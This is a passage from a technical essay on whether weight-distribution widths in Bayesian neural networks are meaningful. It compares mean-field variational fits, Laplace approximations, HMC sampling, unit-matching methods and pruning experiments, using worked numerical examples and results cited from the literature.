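Now suppose the posterior is exactly Gaussian, with means $m$ and precision matrix $\Lambda$ (the inverse of the covariance matrix). For a mean-field Gaussian with means $\mu_i$ and widths $s_i$,

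$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}s_i^2-\sum_i\ln s_i^2+(\mu-m)^\top\Lambda(\mu-m)\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

The best means are the exact ones, $\mu=m$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i^2$ to zero gives $s_i^2=1/\Lambda_{ii}$. This is the variance of weight $i$ when every other weight is held fixed. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) also uses the result $s_i^2=1/\Lambda_{ii}$. The marginal variance of weight $i$, which is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\Lambda^{-1}$, is never smaller than $1/\Lambda_{ii}$, and the two are equal only if weight $i$ is uncorrelated with all the others.

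Take two weights with marginal widths of 1 and a correlation of −0.95:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.95\\-0.95&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda=\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.0975}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.95\\0.95&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean-field width is $\sqrt{0.0975}\approx0.31$. The posterior is a long, thin ridge along which $w_1$ rises as $w_2$ falls, so $w_1$ can vary only slightly when $w_2$ is fixed. An independent Gaussian with the correct widths of 1 would put most of its probability off the ridge. Its KL divergence is 8.1 nats (units of natural logarithm), compared with 1.2 for widths of 0.31.

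This answer depends on the direction of the KL divergence as well as on the independence assumption. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ over the same mean-field family would give widths of 1. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, lists several such measures of distance and sees no reason in advance to call any of them correct.

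The Laplace approximation has the same ambiguity. The full version inverts the whole curvature matrix at the peak, $\Lambda$, and takes the widths from the diagonal of the inverse, which gives a width of 1. For a million weights the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, so practitioners often keep only its diagonal and invert each entry separately, which gives 0.31. A user who counts widths below 0.5 as reliable would accept the weight under the diagonal version and reject it under the full one.

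Redundancy widens the gap between the exact and mean-field widths. In the earlier example of a hundred weights that affect the output only through their sum, suppose the data measure the sum with an error of 0.1. The exact marginal width of each weight is 0.995, but each diagonal entry of $\Lambda$ is $1+1/0.01=101$, so the mean-field width is 0.10.

The marginal and mean-field widths are both correct, but they measure different things. The marginal width is how far a weight could be from its mean if the other weights compensate. The mean-field width is how far the weight can move alone before the fit gets worse, which is closer to how much the network depends on the weight than to how well the data determine it.

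### Settling on one arrangement of the hidden units

When hidden units are interchangeable, their weights have identical exact marginals, but a mean-field fit usually gives them different widths. A single Gaussian can cover two distant peaks only by also putting probability in the low-density region between them. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ penalises this heavily, so the fit tends to cover only one peak.

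For the pair of weights near 3 and −1 in the previous section, a mean-field fit would give something like $u_1=3\pm0.1$ and $u_2=-1\pm0.5$. This is much easier to read than the exact marginals, which both have a mean of 1 and a width of 2.03. But these values apply only when unit 1 is the one near 3, and another random start could swap the two units. Two people who fit the same model to the same data could therefore publish different widths for "the weight from shear stress to hidden unit 4" without either making a mistake.

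The fit can settle between two peaks instead of on one. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians of width 1, starting the fit on one of them. The fit stayed near that peak when the centres were more than about 5 apart, but when they were closer, it moved to the midpoint and became wider than either component. The extra width comes from the distance between two equivalent descriptions of the same function, so it overstates the uncertainty.

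The midpoint between two good weight settings can be a bad network. One experiment used a model with two weights, $f(x)=\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x)$, and data generated by $\alpha|x|$. The settings $(\alpha,-\alpha)$ and $(-\alpha,\alpha)$ both fit perfectly, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ outputs zero for every input. The mean-field fit landed between the posterior's peaks at the two good settings.

They argue that this should get worse in wide networks. For a network with one hidden layer, they prove that the distance from any setting of the weights to its nearest reordered copy shrinks relative to the overall size of the weights as the layer widens. Intuitively, a wide layer contains pairs of similar units, and swapping them changes the weights little. However, whether two peaks merge depends on the distance between them relative to their widths, and the theorem does not address this ratio.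 The theorem also guarantees only that the relative distance between copies shrinks very slowly, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of units.

Their remedy replaces $q$ with its average over all the orderings $g$ in the set $G$ of allowed reorderings:

$$q^{G}(w)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}q(g^{-1}w),\qquad \mathrm{ELBO}(q^G)=\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+I(g;w).$$

The added term $I(g;w)$ is the mutual information between the ordering and the weights, which measures how much can be learned from a sampled set of weights about the ordering that produced it. For two units it is nearly $\ln2$ when the peaks are far apart and zero when they coincide, so maximising the new objective favours a fit that stays on one peak. Gelberg and colleagues estimate the term from a few random orderings because summing over all of them would be impossible.

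With twenty terms in that estimate, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 88.38% to 88.41% for a network with 5 hidden units and from 95.43% to 95.55% for one with 30. These gains are small, and the estimate becomes noisier as the network grows. The averaged distribution $q^G$ approximates the posterior better than the single component $q$ does, but it gives interchangeable units identical marginals again, so anyone who wants to interpret the weights still has to read the widths from $q$.

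### Why some weights return to the prior

In other cases a mean-field fit leaves many weights at exactly their prior widths. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) describes one mechanism, which Trippe and Turner studied in 2017 as over-pruning. The fit concentrates a hidden unit's outgoing weight at zero. The unit's incoming weights then have no effect on the output, so the fit can return them to the prior, which removes their share of the penalty for differing from it.

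With a standard normal prior, an outgoing weight with mean 0 and width 0.01 adds a penalty of $\tfrac12(0.01^2-1-\ln0.01^2)\approx4.1$ nats. If the unit has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel of a small image, switching it off reduces the total penalty when each incoming weight had a penalty of a little more than 0.005 nats. Switching off a unit that contributes little to the fit therefore loses little.

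The widths around such a unit are easy to misread. Under Mullachery and colleagues' interpretation, the outgoing weight's narrow base makes it "decidedly certain", but the weight only disconnects the unit. Ahamed's criterion works better here, because the incoming weights have not moved from the prior and have in fact learned nothing.

Kurle and colleagues study a collapse that affects every weight at once. In their model the output is the average of $K$ weights plus noise, and the prior variance of each weight grows in proportion to $K$, so that the prior on the average is always the same. By the rule $s_i^2=1/\Lambda_{ii}$, the mean-field width as a fraction of the prior width is

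$$\Big(1+\frac{N\sigma_0^2}{K\sigma_y^2}\Big)^{-1/2},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations, $\sigma_y^2$ the noise variance and $\sigma_0^2$ the prior variance of the average. One of their settings has ten observations, $\sigma_0^2=1$ and $\sigma_y^2\approx0.059$, which gives these values:

| Number of weights | Exact width (fraction of prior) | Mean-field width (fraction of prior) | Exact standard deviation of the average | Mean-field standard deviation of the average |
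|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The exact joint posterior determines the average to within 0.08 however many weights there are. The mean-field fit omits the correlations that constrain the average, so with 1,000 weights its uncertainty about the average is nearly the prior value of 1. A weight may therefore stay at its prior width because the fit has discarded most of the information in the data, or because the weight is redundant in the exact posterior, and the width alone can't distinguish these cases.

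To explain the collapse, Kurle and colleagues compare the mean-field fit with one that averages over every shift of the weights that leaves their sum unchanged. The two make identical predictions, but the mean-field fit has an extra penalty, called the invariance gap. This gap disappears if both distributions return to the prior. If the fit keeps the correct predictions, the gap grows by about 2.1 nats with each additional weight in the setting above. A fit can score better than the prior only if its total penalty is smaller than its improvement in fit to the data, which is at most about 171 nats for these ten observations. From 84 weights upwards, the mean-field distribution that predicts correctly therefore scores worse than the prior. Kurle and colleagues show that similar shifts exist inside neural networks, but they have no efficient way to correct for them there.

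Coker and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with odd activation functions ($\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, as with tanh). If the noise is Gaussian, the predictions of the best mean-field fit converge to those of the prior as the layers widen, whatever the dataset. The penalty again has a ceiling that does not depend on width, and the largest change in the predictions possible at a fixed penalty shrinks like one over the square root of the number of units. With two observations, at −1 and +1, and more than about a thousand hidden units, the fitted mean was within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean.

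Their bounds are too loose to be very informative about networks of the sizes people usually train. They also give a counterexample to the theorem for ReLU networks, but show that a ReLU network can still underfit.

### The case for mean-field fits in deep networks

David MacKay rejected the diagonal approximation in 1992 because the weights of a neural network are strongly correlated. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) reply in *Liberty or Depth* that the restriction matters much less in deep networks, since independent weights can combine into correlated effects. For example, let two inputs feed one hidden unit that passes on its total unchanged, so that the output is $v(u_ax_a+u_bx_b)$. The slopes for the two inputs are $vu_a$ and $vu_b$. Even if all three weights are independent,

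$$\operatorname{Cov}(vu_a,\,vu_b)=\mathbb E[u_a]\,\mathbb E[u_b]\operatorname{Var}(v),$$

because both slopes share $v$. They prove that a linear network with three or more layers of weights can have correlations between every pair of its slopes, and they extend part of this result to networks with activations similar to the ReLU.

They also prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate almost any predictive distribution as closely as desired, if the second layer is wide enough. In their construction, random noise passes through the first layer alongside the input, and the remaining weights convert the noise into a draw from the required distribution.

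This result is compatible with the collapse results. As Kurle and colleagues point out, it shows only that a suitable mean-field distribution exists. That distribution can still have a low ELBO, in which case variational inference will select a different one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their result.

Their experiments, which bear more directly on the widths, used HMC to sample networks of about 1,000 weights on a small two-class problem. They then fitted two Gaussians to the main peak, one with correlations and one without. Omitting the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but apparently only slightly worse in deeper ones. If the weights within a peak really are almost uncorrelated, the mean-field width and the marginal width within that peak are nearly equal, so there is no need to choose between 0.31 and 1.

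I don't think the evidence goes that far. Farquhar plots the information lost by omitting correlations on a scale that runs to tens of billions of nats. In the example with a hundred weights and one sum, the loss is only about 4 nats, which would look like zero on that plot, but the two widths differ tenfold.

Farquhar also examined published HMC samples from larger networks. A text classifier had a mostly diagonal covariance matrix, while an image classifier had visible correlations in its middle and later layers. He warns that these correlations could be estimation errors, because there were as few as 150 samples for layers of up to 1,000 weights. Sampling error can also hide real correlations. In the sum example, any two of the hundred weights have a correlation of only −0.01, while a correlation estimated from 150 samples has a sampling error of around 0.08. A covariance matrix can therefore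 look diagonal when the weights jointly obey a tight constraint.

For predictions, the case for ignoring correlations between weights is reasonably good. On a small flower-classification dataset, a fit with full correlations beat a mean-field fit, which ignores them, in networks with one hidden layer but not in deeper ones. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, Farquhar and colleagues compare published results for Gaussians fitted to the weights that training passes through. One network scored 78.6% with or without correlations, but its calibration error was 0.020 with them and 0.046 without, which is not negligible. Farquhar concedes that people rarely use mean-field variational inference in practice because it gives poor results, which he attributes partly to noisy gradients during fitting.

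These approximation methods were not meant to make single weights interpretable. Farquhar and colleagues write that one does not care about the distribution over the weights for its own sake, since most decisions depend only on the predictions. To match a predictive distribution closely, the construction in their existence proof has to make the variance of many weights very small, however uncertain the predictions are. Those small variances would not indicate how well the data had determined the weights.

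## Measurements: what sampled and fitted weight distributions look like

An exact posterior should give wide marginals that are identical for interchangeable units, and a mean-field fit should usually give narrower ones. Checking this on a network of realistic size requires samples from something close to the exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues made the best-known attempt to get them in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), running HMC on 512 of Google's TPUv3 chips. Their networks included a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and one that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

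For each sample, HMC gives a simulated particle a random push, simulates its motion for a while, and then accepts or rejects its final position. Each step requires computing the slope of the loss over the whole training set, so a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data.

The particle's travel time has to suit the spread of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues chose $\pi\sigma/2$, where $\sigma$ is the prior width of each weight. If the posterior were just the Gaussian prior, each weight would oscillate with period $2\pi\sigma$, and a quarter of a period would give a sample independent of the last one. The choice therefore assumes that the posterior has roughly the scale of the prior, which they argue is true of large networks. In their tests this travel time did well on accuracy, likelihood and calibration. This is indirect evidence for the assumption, but it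 agrees with what Kobialka and colleagues later found in much smaller networks, where many marginals stayed close to the prior.

### Chains that agree on predictions but not on weights

To check whether separate chains had found the same distribution, Izmailov and colleagues computed a standard diagnostic, $\hat R$, for every weight and every predicted probability:

$$\hat R\approx\frac{\text{variance of the samples from all chains pooled}}{\text{average variance within one chain}}.$$

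An $\hat R$ near 1 means that each chain covers the same range as all of them together. $\hat R$ can be large for a harmless reason, as with the earlier pair of weights near 3 and −1. Suppose $u_1$ is $3\pm0.1$ in one chain and $-1\pm0.5$ in another, where the two units have swapped. The average variance within a chain is 0.13 and the pooled variance is 4.13, so $\hat R$ is about 32. The two chains still sample the same functions, so $\hat R$ for any prediction is 1.

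In the HMC chains, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the photographs and 98% on the film reviews. $\hat R$ was also small for most weights, but it was very large for some, and the axis of the image network's histogram runs to 60. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that HMC explores functions surprisingly well but weights not nearly as well. With a fixed computing budget, two chains predicted slightly better than one, and a third added almost nothing.

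Using more chains can greatly change the measured width of a weight's distribution. By the definition above, the pooled width is $\sqrt{\hat R}$ times the typical width within a chain, so a weight with $\hat R=25$ looks five times as uncertain when all the chains are pooled. A small $\hat R$ doesn't necessarily mean that the data constrained the weight, because a weight that keeps its prior distribution in every chain also has an $\hat R$ of 1.

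### Whether the chains covered the posterior

In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq objects that the chains probably did not sample the posterior properly. In his view, a network's architecture gives simple functions exponentially more weight settings than complex ones. Exact Bayesian updating should then favour simple functions, which generalise well, and ordinary training should at best match it. He reads the HMC paper as reporting that HMC generalised worse than ordinary training, and takes this as a sign that the sampler failed.

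He suspects that good agreement on predictions hid the failure. To sample the posterior over weights correctly, a chain has to spend time in each basin of good weights in proportion to that basin's share of the probability. Chains that jumped rapidly between small basins could give similar predictions while undersampling the large basins, where the simple solutions are. He cites the large $\hat R$ values for some weights as support.

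His premise doesn't fit the paper's main results. Izmailov and colleagues report significant gains over standard training, and in the abstract posted in April 2021 they also claim gains over deep ensembles. Their Bayesian networks did generalise surprisingly badly on shifted data, such as images with added noise. Even an exact posterior can do badly there, because Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee good predictions on test data from a different source than the training data.

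The mechanism he proposes is also doubtful. HMC's accept-or-reject rule makes a chain visit every region in proportion to its posterior probability if it runs long enough. A chain that moved freely between basins would approach those proportions quickly. Large $\hat R$ values suggest instead that some chains cannot reach the regions where others are.

Bushnaq is still right that chains can agree on predictions despite poor sampling, since they could all have missed the same large basin. But $\hat R$ for the weights can reach 32 just because hidden units are swapped between chains, so a high value doesn't prove that the sampling was bad. A more useful test would reorder the hidden units to correspond across chains, then recompute $\hat R$ for the weights.

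In the post's comments, one person agreed with Bushnaq and nobody defended the sampler. In a related thread on the forum for the statistics software Stan, *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a user was surprised that $\hat R$ was mostly low in networks that should have many peaks and unidentified weights. The closest thing to a considered reply is *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which advocates sampling but doesn't mention Bushnaq. Sommer and Rügamer concede that no one can guarantee convergence in large networks on a realistic budget. They call diagnostics on weights uninformative when the weights are not identifiable, and warn that diagnostics on predictions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike. By their reasoning, neither of the $\hat R$ results can settle the dispute.

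### Matching hidden units before measuring widths

The widths are easier to examine directly in a smaller network. In *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2023) used a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, such a network has 407,050 weights. They gave each weight a standard Gaussian prior and ran HMC in rounds of 500 simulation steps. After discarding the first 600 rounds, they saved the weights every tenth round until they had 1,000 samples. For comparison, they trained a deep ensemble of five networks and a mean-field variational fit.

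They wanted to summarise the samples by one mean and one width per weight, as a mean-field fit does. Taking the mean and standard deviation of each weight across the raw samples mixes up units that have changed places. They therefore matched the units first, with a published method known as rebasin:

1. Choose one sampled network as the reference.
2. Feed the same images to the reference and to another sample, and record the output of every hidden unit. Let $a_i$ be the list of outputs from unit $i$ of the reference, and $b_j$ the list from unit $j$ of the other network.
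3. Find the ordering $\pi$ that makes $\sum_i\|a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\|^2$ as small as possible. This is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it without trying all $512!$ orderings.
4. Reorder the second network's hidden units accordingly, moving each unit's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights together. The network's function doesn't change.
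5. Repeat this for every sample, and only then compute the means and widths.

In the two-unit example, suppose the reference has weights $(3,-1)$ and the next sample has weights $(-0.9,\,3.1)$. For simplicity, we compare the weights directly. Without a swap, the squared differences add up to $3.9^2+4.1^2=32.02$. Swapping the sample's units reduces the total to 0.02, so the method swaps them. This changes the average of the first weight from 1.05, which is close to neither unit's weight, to 3.05.

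Xiao and colleagues also tested the matching on a case with a known answer. They shuffled a network's starting weights by a chosen number of pairwise swaps, trained the shuffled and unshuffled versions on differently ordered data, and then matched the results. The method recovered the number of swaps almost exactly across the range from 0 to 511, so training itself had hardly reordered the units. Laurent and colleagues sorted the units of a larger image classifier by size at each training step. The order changed a lot while the learning rate was high, but showed no particular sign of changing in the last phase. Both results concern networks that share a starting point. Independently trained networks are harder to match, since their units need not correspond.

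To judge the summaries, Xiao and colleagues drew new networks from each fitted Gaussian, sampling each weight independently, and compared their average predictions with those of the original HMC samples. In the table below, total variation is the average difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Weight distribution | Same answer as HMC samples | Total variation from HMC samples | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the single network at the means |
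|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC samples | 100% | 0 | 98.43% | – |
| Gaussian from raw HMC samples | 12.12% | 0.864 | 11.11% | 28.06% |
| Gaussian from matched HMC samples | 82.49% | 0.657 | 82.34% | 92.25% |
| Five-network ensemble | 99.31% | 0.023 | 98.66% | – |
| Gaussian from raw ensemble | 52.39% | 0.721 | 52.25% | 86.40% |
| Gaussian from matched ensemble | 98.68% | 0.050 | 97.72% | 97.97% |
| Mean-field variational fit | 98.85% | 0.024 | 98.11% | 98.04% |

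The raw HMC means and widths give accuracy close to that of guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time. Matching the units recovers most of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that swapped units caused much of the loss. The matched HMC Gaussian is still 16 points less accurate than the samples it summarises, and its probabilities are still far off (total variation 0.657).

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the matching may work less well for HMC samples because their losses differ. Another explanation is that the matched HMC widths are close to marginal widths, and independent draws with marginal widths ignore the dependence between weights. In the earlier example of a hundred weights, the data fix the sum to within 0.1 and each marginal width is 0.995. Independent draws with those widths would give the sum a standard deviation of about 10. The mean-field fit also treats the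 weights as independent, but its widths are fitted under that assumption, and it loses almost no accuracy.

So the matched HMC widths could be accurate as marginals and still produce bad networks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the single network at the matched means doesn't use the widths and is still 6 points worse than the samples.

Matching can also make widths too small, because it always picks the ordering with the closest agreement, even where there is no real correspondence. For example, if two weights are independently $1\pm0.5$, sorting them reduces each width from 0.5 to about 0.41. Xiao and colleagues found that matching reduced the widths overall, as they expected, but some of that reduction could come from this effect.

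### Weights that keep their prior width

Many weights in both the HMC samples and the variational fit had widths close to 1, the width of the prior, and matching the HMC samples did not change this. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian methods had identified these weights as unnecessary.

The corner pixels of these images are black in every training picture, so the weights leaving them always multiply zero. Their exact posterior is the prior, and a fitted distribution that matches the prior is correct. Other weights may match the prior because they are redundant or because the mean-field fit collapsed, and the histogram of widths does not distinguish these cases.

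Xiao and colleagues pruned the networks at various levels, removing the weights with the widest distributions first and keeping as few as 10%. A hybrid that took its means from the matched ensemble and its widths from the matched HMC samples gave the best results. At the same level of pruning, it was significantly more accurate than versions that took both from the ensemble or both from HMC. This supports a modest form of the interpretability claim, that in this network a wide HMC marginal was a useful sign that the network could do without the weight.

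The ensemble's own widths probably did poorly partly because Xiao and colleagues trained the ensemble with the equivalent of weight decay. This pulls a useless weight towards zero in every member, so its width across the five members is small. HMC samples the same weight from across its whole prior, so its width is about 1. Pruning the widest weights first would therefore remove the weight early using HMC widths but late using ensemble widths. A width calculated from five values is also a rough estimate, with a typical error of about a third even when the values are Gaussian.

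The reported pruning curves omit the obvious baseline of deleting the weights with the smallest means, so it's unclear whether the HMC widths add any information beyond what an ordinary trained network provides. Other pruning studies include this baseline.

### How close the approximations come to trained networks

HMC on this scale is unaffordable for most users, so it matters how well cheaper methods reproduce a distribution over weights. Laurent and colleagues measured this by training 1,000 separate networks for each of three image tasks and comparing them with 100 samples from each approximation. Their measure was the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its simplest form is

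$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(w,w')+\mathbb E\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(w,v).$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are weights from two trained networks, $v$ and $v'$ are weights from two samples of the approximation, and $k$ is a similarity score that is high when its arguments are close. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel. For each layer, Laurent and colleagues calculated the discrepancy with twenty versions of $k$ and took the median. They then averaged the medians across layers, weighted by layer size. They repeated the calculation after rescaling and sorting the units to remove the symmetries.

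They applied most methods both around one trained network and around ten. The table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. Stochastic gradient HMC is a version of HMC that needs less computation because it uses only a random part of the data at each step. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through.

| Method | Discrepancy, one / ten networks | Discrepancy without symmetries, one / ten | Accuracy, one / ten |
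|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational | 9.0 / 6.1 | 10.2 / 5.6 | 57.6% / 66.3% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 7.5 / – | 7.9 / – | 69.3% / – |
| SWAG | 6.7 / 5.0 | 7.2 / 5.4 | 66.7% / 68.4% |
| Laplace | 5.7 / 0.6 | 7.0 / 4.3 | 70.7% / 75.2% |
| Dropout | 4.5 / 0.7 | 7.5 / 4.5 | 69.3% / 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble | – / 0.0 | – / 0.0 | – / 75.9% |

The mean-field fit had the largest discrepancy in every column. Every method tested with both one network and ten did better with ten, though the symmetries partly hid this advantage. Before the symmetries were removed, SWAG around ten networks (5.0) scored worse than dropout around one (4.5). Afterwards, every ten-network method beat every one-network method.

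The deep ensemble's perfect score is close to automatic because its members are separately trained networks, like the 1,000 networks in the target. The target is the distribution that training produces, not the posterior from Bayes' rule. A sampler that let useless weights vary across the whole prior, as Bayes' rule requires, could score badly against networks in which weight decay has pulled those weights towards zero. The table is therefore a fair guide to how well each method reproduces the results of repeated training, but a much weaker guide to whether the reported widths are correct posterior widths.

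A close match in weights does not guarantee good predictions either. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the Laplace approximation around one network had the lowest discrepancy of the one-network methods (5.5, against 9.5 for dropout), but its accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 56.4% for dropout. Across the three tasks, methods based on ten networks recognised unfamiliar images better, while methods based on one network were often better calibrated.

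Another test, which requires no target distribution, checks whether a method updates consistently. Under Bayes' rule, updating on half the data and then on the other half gives the same posterior as updating on all of it at once. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* reports strong evidence that variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and a form of Langevin sampling all fail to do this, and forget old data when new data arrive in sequence. The width of a weight distribution from one of these methods may therefore depend on the order of the data as well as the data themselves.

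### Longer and cheaper sampling

Since 2021, researchers have run samplers for longer and made them more efficient. In *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2025) examined sampling budgets far beyond those of earlier work. They argue that staying in one region does not necessarily put a sampler at a disadvantage. This is easy to believe for predictions, since regions that differ only in the order of the hidden units contain the same functions.

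Their later paper, whose large sampling runs appeared above, shows how the joint distribution changes as a network grows. The model is the linear network with one input and $M$ hidden units, fitted to data in which $y$ equals $x$ plus noise. With one hidden unit, the product of its two weights has to be near 1, so the samples form two curved bands, one with both weights positive and the other with both negative. With more units, the bands merge into a rounder cloud centred on zero, which looks increasingly like the prior. A reader could learn the slope from the one-unit plot but almost nothing about it from each pair of weights in a larger network, even though the slope of the whole network is just as well determined.

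Sommer and Rügamer argue that such sampling is now practical for much larger networks. The chains usually start from networks that are already trained. Sampling then takes about as long as training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. For a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on the aerofoil-noise data, an ensemble needed 35 separately trained networks to match one chain of 1,000 samples, and took longer to run.

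Sommer and Rügamer's position paper also collects results from larger models. On CIFAR-10, sampling the 11.2 million weights of an image classifier gave 91% accuracy, against 90% for a deep ensemble. The average log-probability of the correct answer was −0.26 against −0.30, or typical probabilities of about 77% and 74%. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, accuracy was 77% with both methods, but sampling raised the typical probability from about 37% to 46%. When other researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3, it became better at detecting unfamiliar text, but its loss on English rose from 4.20 to 4.40. These results were chosen as examples for the position paper, and the first two come from Sommer's own earlier work, so they are better evidence that sampling can work at this scale than that it usually performs better.

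These measurements all concern predictions. The changes that made sampling practical also make the widths of the weight distributions harder to interpret. Sommer and Rügamer recommend dropping HMC's accept-or-reject step in large networks because they expect the resulting bias to be smaller than the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. They also acknowledge that the chains remain local. If a user pools chains that started from different trained networks, the variance of each weight is its average variance within a chain plus the variance of its chain means. The variance of the chain means depends partly on the random starts and on which unit took on which role. Predicting with the samples can also take up to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, because every stored network has to process every new input.

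### Widths that grow while predictions become more certain

Choi and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving a distribution only to the last layer. Their main dataset records how 13,962 molecules divide between octanol and water. They reserved a fifth of the molecules for testing, so the rise in average width described earlier, from 0.05 to 0.11, occurred as the training set grew from about 110 molecules (1% of the remainder) to about 2,200 (20%).

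The output layer is simple enough to show how widths can grow while predictions become more certain. For one molecule the numbers $z_i$ are fixed, and the prediction is $y=\sum_i z_iw_i+b$. The variance of a weighted sum is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid z)=\sum_i z_i^2\operatorname{Var}(w_i)+2\sum_{i<j}z_iz_j\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,w_j)+\operatorname{Var}(b),$$

if $b$ is independent of the weights. The mean-field approximation sets every covariance to zero. Choi and colleagues found that $b$ contributed very little, which leaves the formula given earlier, $\sum_i z_i^2\sigma_i^2$.

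Take two dimensions. With little data, let both widths be 0.05 and let $z=(1,\,1)$. The variance is $0.0025+0.0025=0.005$, so the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.071. With more data, let the widths be 0.02 and 0.20, and let $z=(1.4,\,0.1)$, which has almost the same length. The variance is now

$$1.4^2\times0.02^2+0.1^2\times0.20^2=0.00078+0.0004=0.00118,$$

and the standard deviation is 0.034. The average width has gone from 0.05 to 0.11, as in the real data, while the uncertainty of the prediction has halved. If the network had put its signal on the wide weight instead, with $z=(0.1,\,1.4)$, the standard deviation would be 0.28.

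The formula also shows why a user cannot tell from the widths which predictions to doubt. Every molecule goes through the same output weights, so the $\sigma_i$ are the same for every prediction. Any difference between molecules in this part of the uncertainty must come from $z$. Choi and colleagues found larger values of $z$ in the 5% of test molecules with the most uncertain predictions. Many of these molecules lay at the edges of the data, where there were few similar examples.

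Choi and colleagues tested whether the pairing of large $z_i$ with narrow weights affects the uncertainty by trying to prevent it with three penalties. One pushed $z$ towards the wide weights, and the other two restricted the size of $z$ in different ways. All three weakened the pairing, made the predictions less certain and increased the errors. As they point out, the penalties also changed the overall size of $z$ and how many of its components the network used, so these results do not isolate the pairing as the cause.

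Two further experiments changed the widths more directly. Scaling down the KL term in the training objective reduced the widths, especially in models with more data, but hardly changed the errors or the predictive uncertainty. Giving the output weights a narrower prior also reduced the widths, but made the predictions less accurate and less certain. Performance dropped sharply when the prior width fell below about 0.01. Choi and colleagues then reversed their first experiment by rewarding the pairing during training. The predictive uncertainty fell, while the average width and the errors barely changed. Calibration stayed about the same on the main dataset and became slightly worse on some of the others.

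None of this establishes why the widths grew. If the body of the network and the noise variance $\sigma_y^2$ had been fixed, the mean-field rule from the previous section would have given

$$\sigma_i=\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sigma_y^2}\sum_n z_{n,i}^2\Big)^{-1/2},$$

where $n$ runs over the training molecules. Adding molecules can only make this smaller, so something else in the model or its training must have changed.

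One possible explanation is the scale of $z$. If the body divides every $z_i$ by 2.2 and the output layer multiplies the means and widths of its weights by 2.2, the predictions and their uncertainty stay the same, but a width of 0.05 becomes 0.11. For a weight with a mean near zero, this also lowers the KL penalty by about 0.8 nats, which improves the training objective. This explanation would fit the experiment in which a weaker KL term shrank the widths without changing the predictions. However, it does not explain why the effect should increase with the amount of data, and Choi and colleagues did not test it. They tentatively suggest that the body and the output weights adapt to each other as more data improve $z$.

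The paper does not claim that an exact posterior would widen with more data, because its widths come from a mean-field fit to one layer, on top of a body trained on the same data. It is unknown whether the finding holds for correlated approximations, the Laplace approximation, dropout, ensembles or fully Bayesian networks.

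## Pruning experiments: whether widths show which weights matter

The widths that Choi and colleagues measured were a poor guide to the reliability of predictions, but widths might still show which weights a network depends on. Pruning tests this directly. A researcher ranks the weights by signal-to-noise ratio ($|\mu_i|/\sigma_i$, the size of the mean divided by the width), sets the lowest-ranked to zero and measures how much accuracy remains.

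Pruning by the ratio of mean to width can remove weights in a different order than pruning the smallest first. Suppose weight A is $2.0\pm1.0$ and weight B is $0.3\pm0.05$. Pruning by size deletes B first, while pruning by ratio deletes A first, because A's ratio is 2 and B's is 6. If the network turns out to depend more on B, the widths have provided information about the weights' importance that the means alone did not.

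### From description length to pruning

The idea goes back to an argument about compression that Hinton and van Camp made in 1993. Imagine a sender who knows the correct outputs for a set of inputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender can transmit a network and then a list of corrections to its errors. More precise weights shorten the list of corrections but take more bits to transmit, so the sender looks for the shortest total message. As Blundell and colleagues note, the length of that message is the quantity that variational inference minimises, which is the negative of the ELBO. With a standard normal prior, one weight contributes

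$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big)\ \text{nats}.$$

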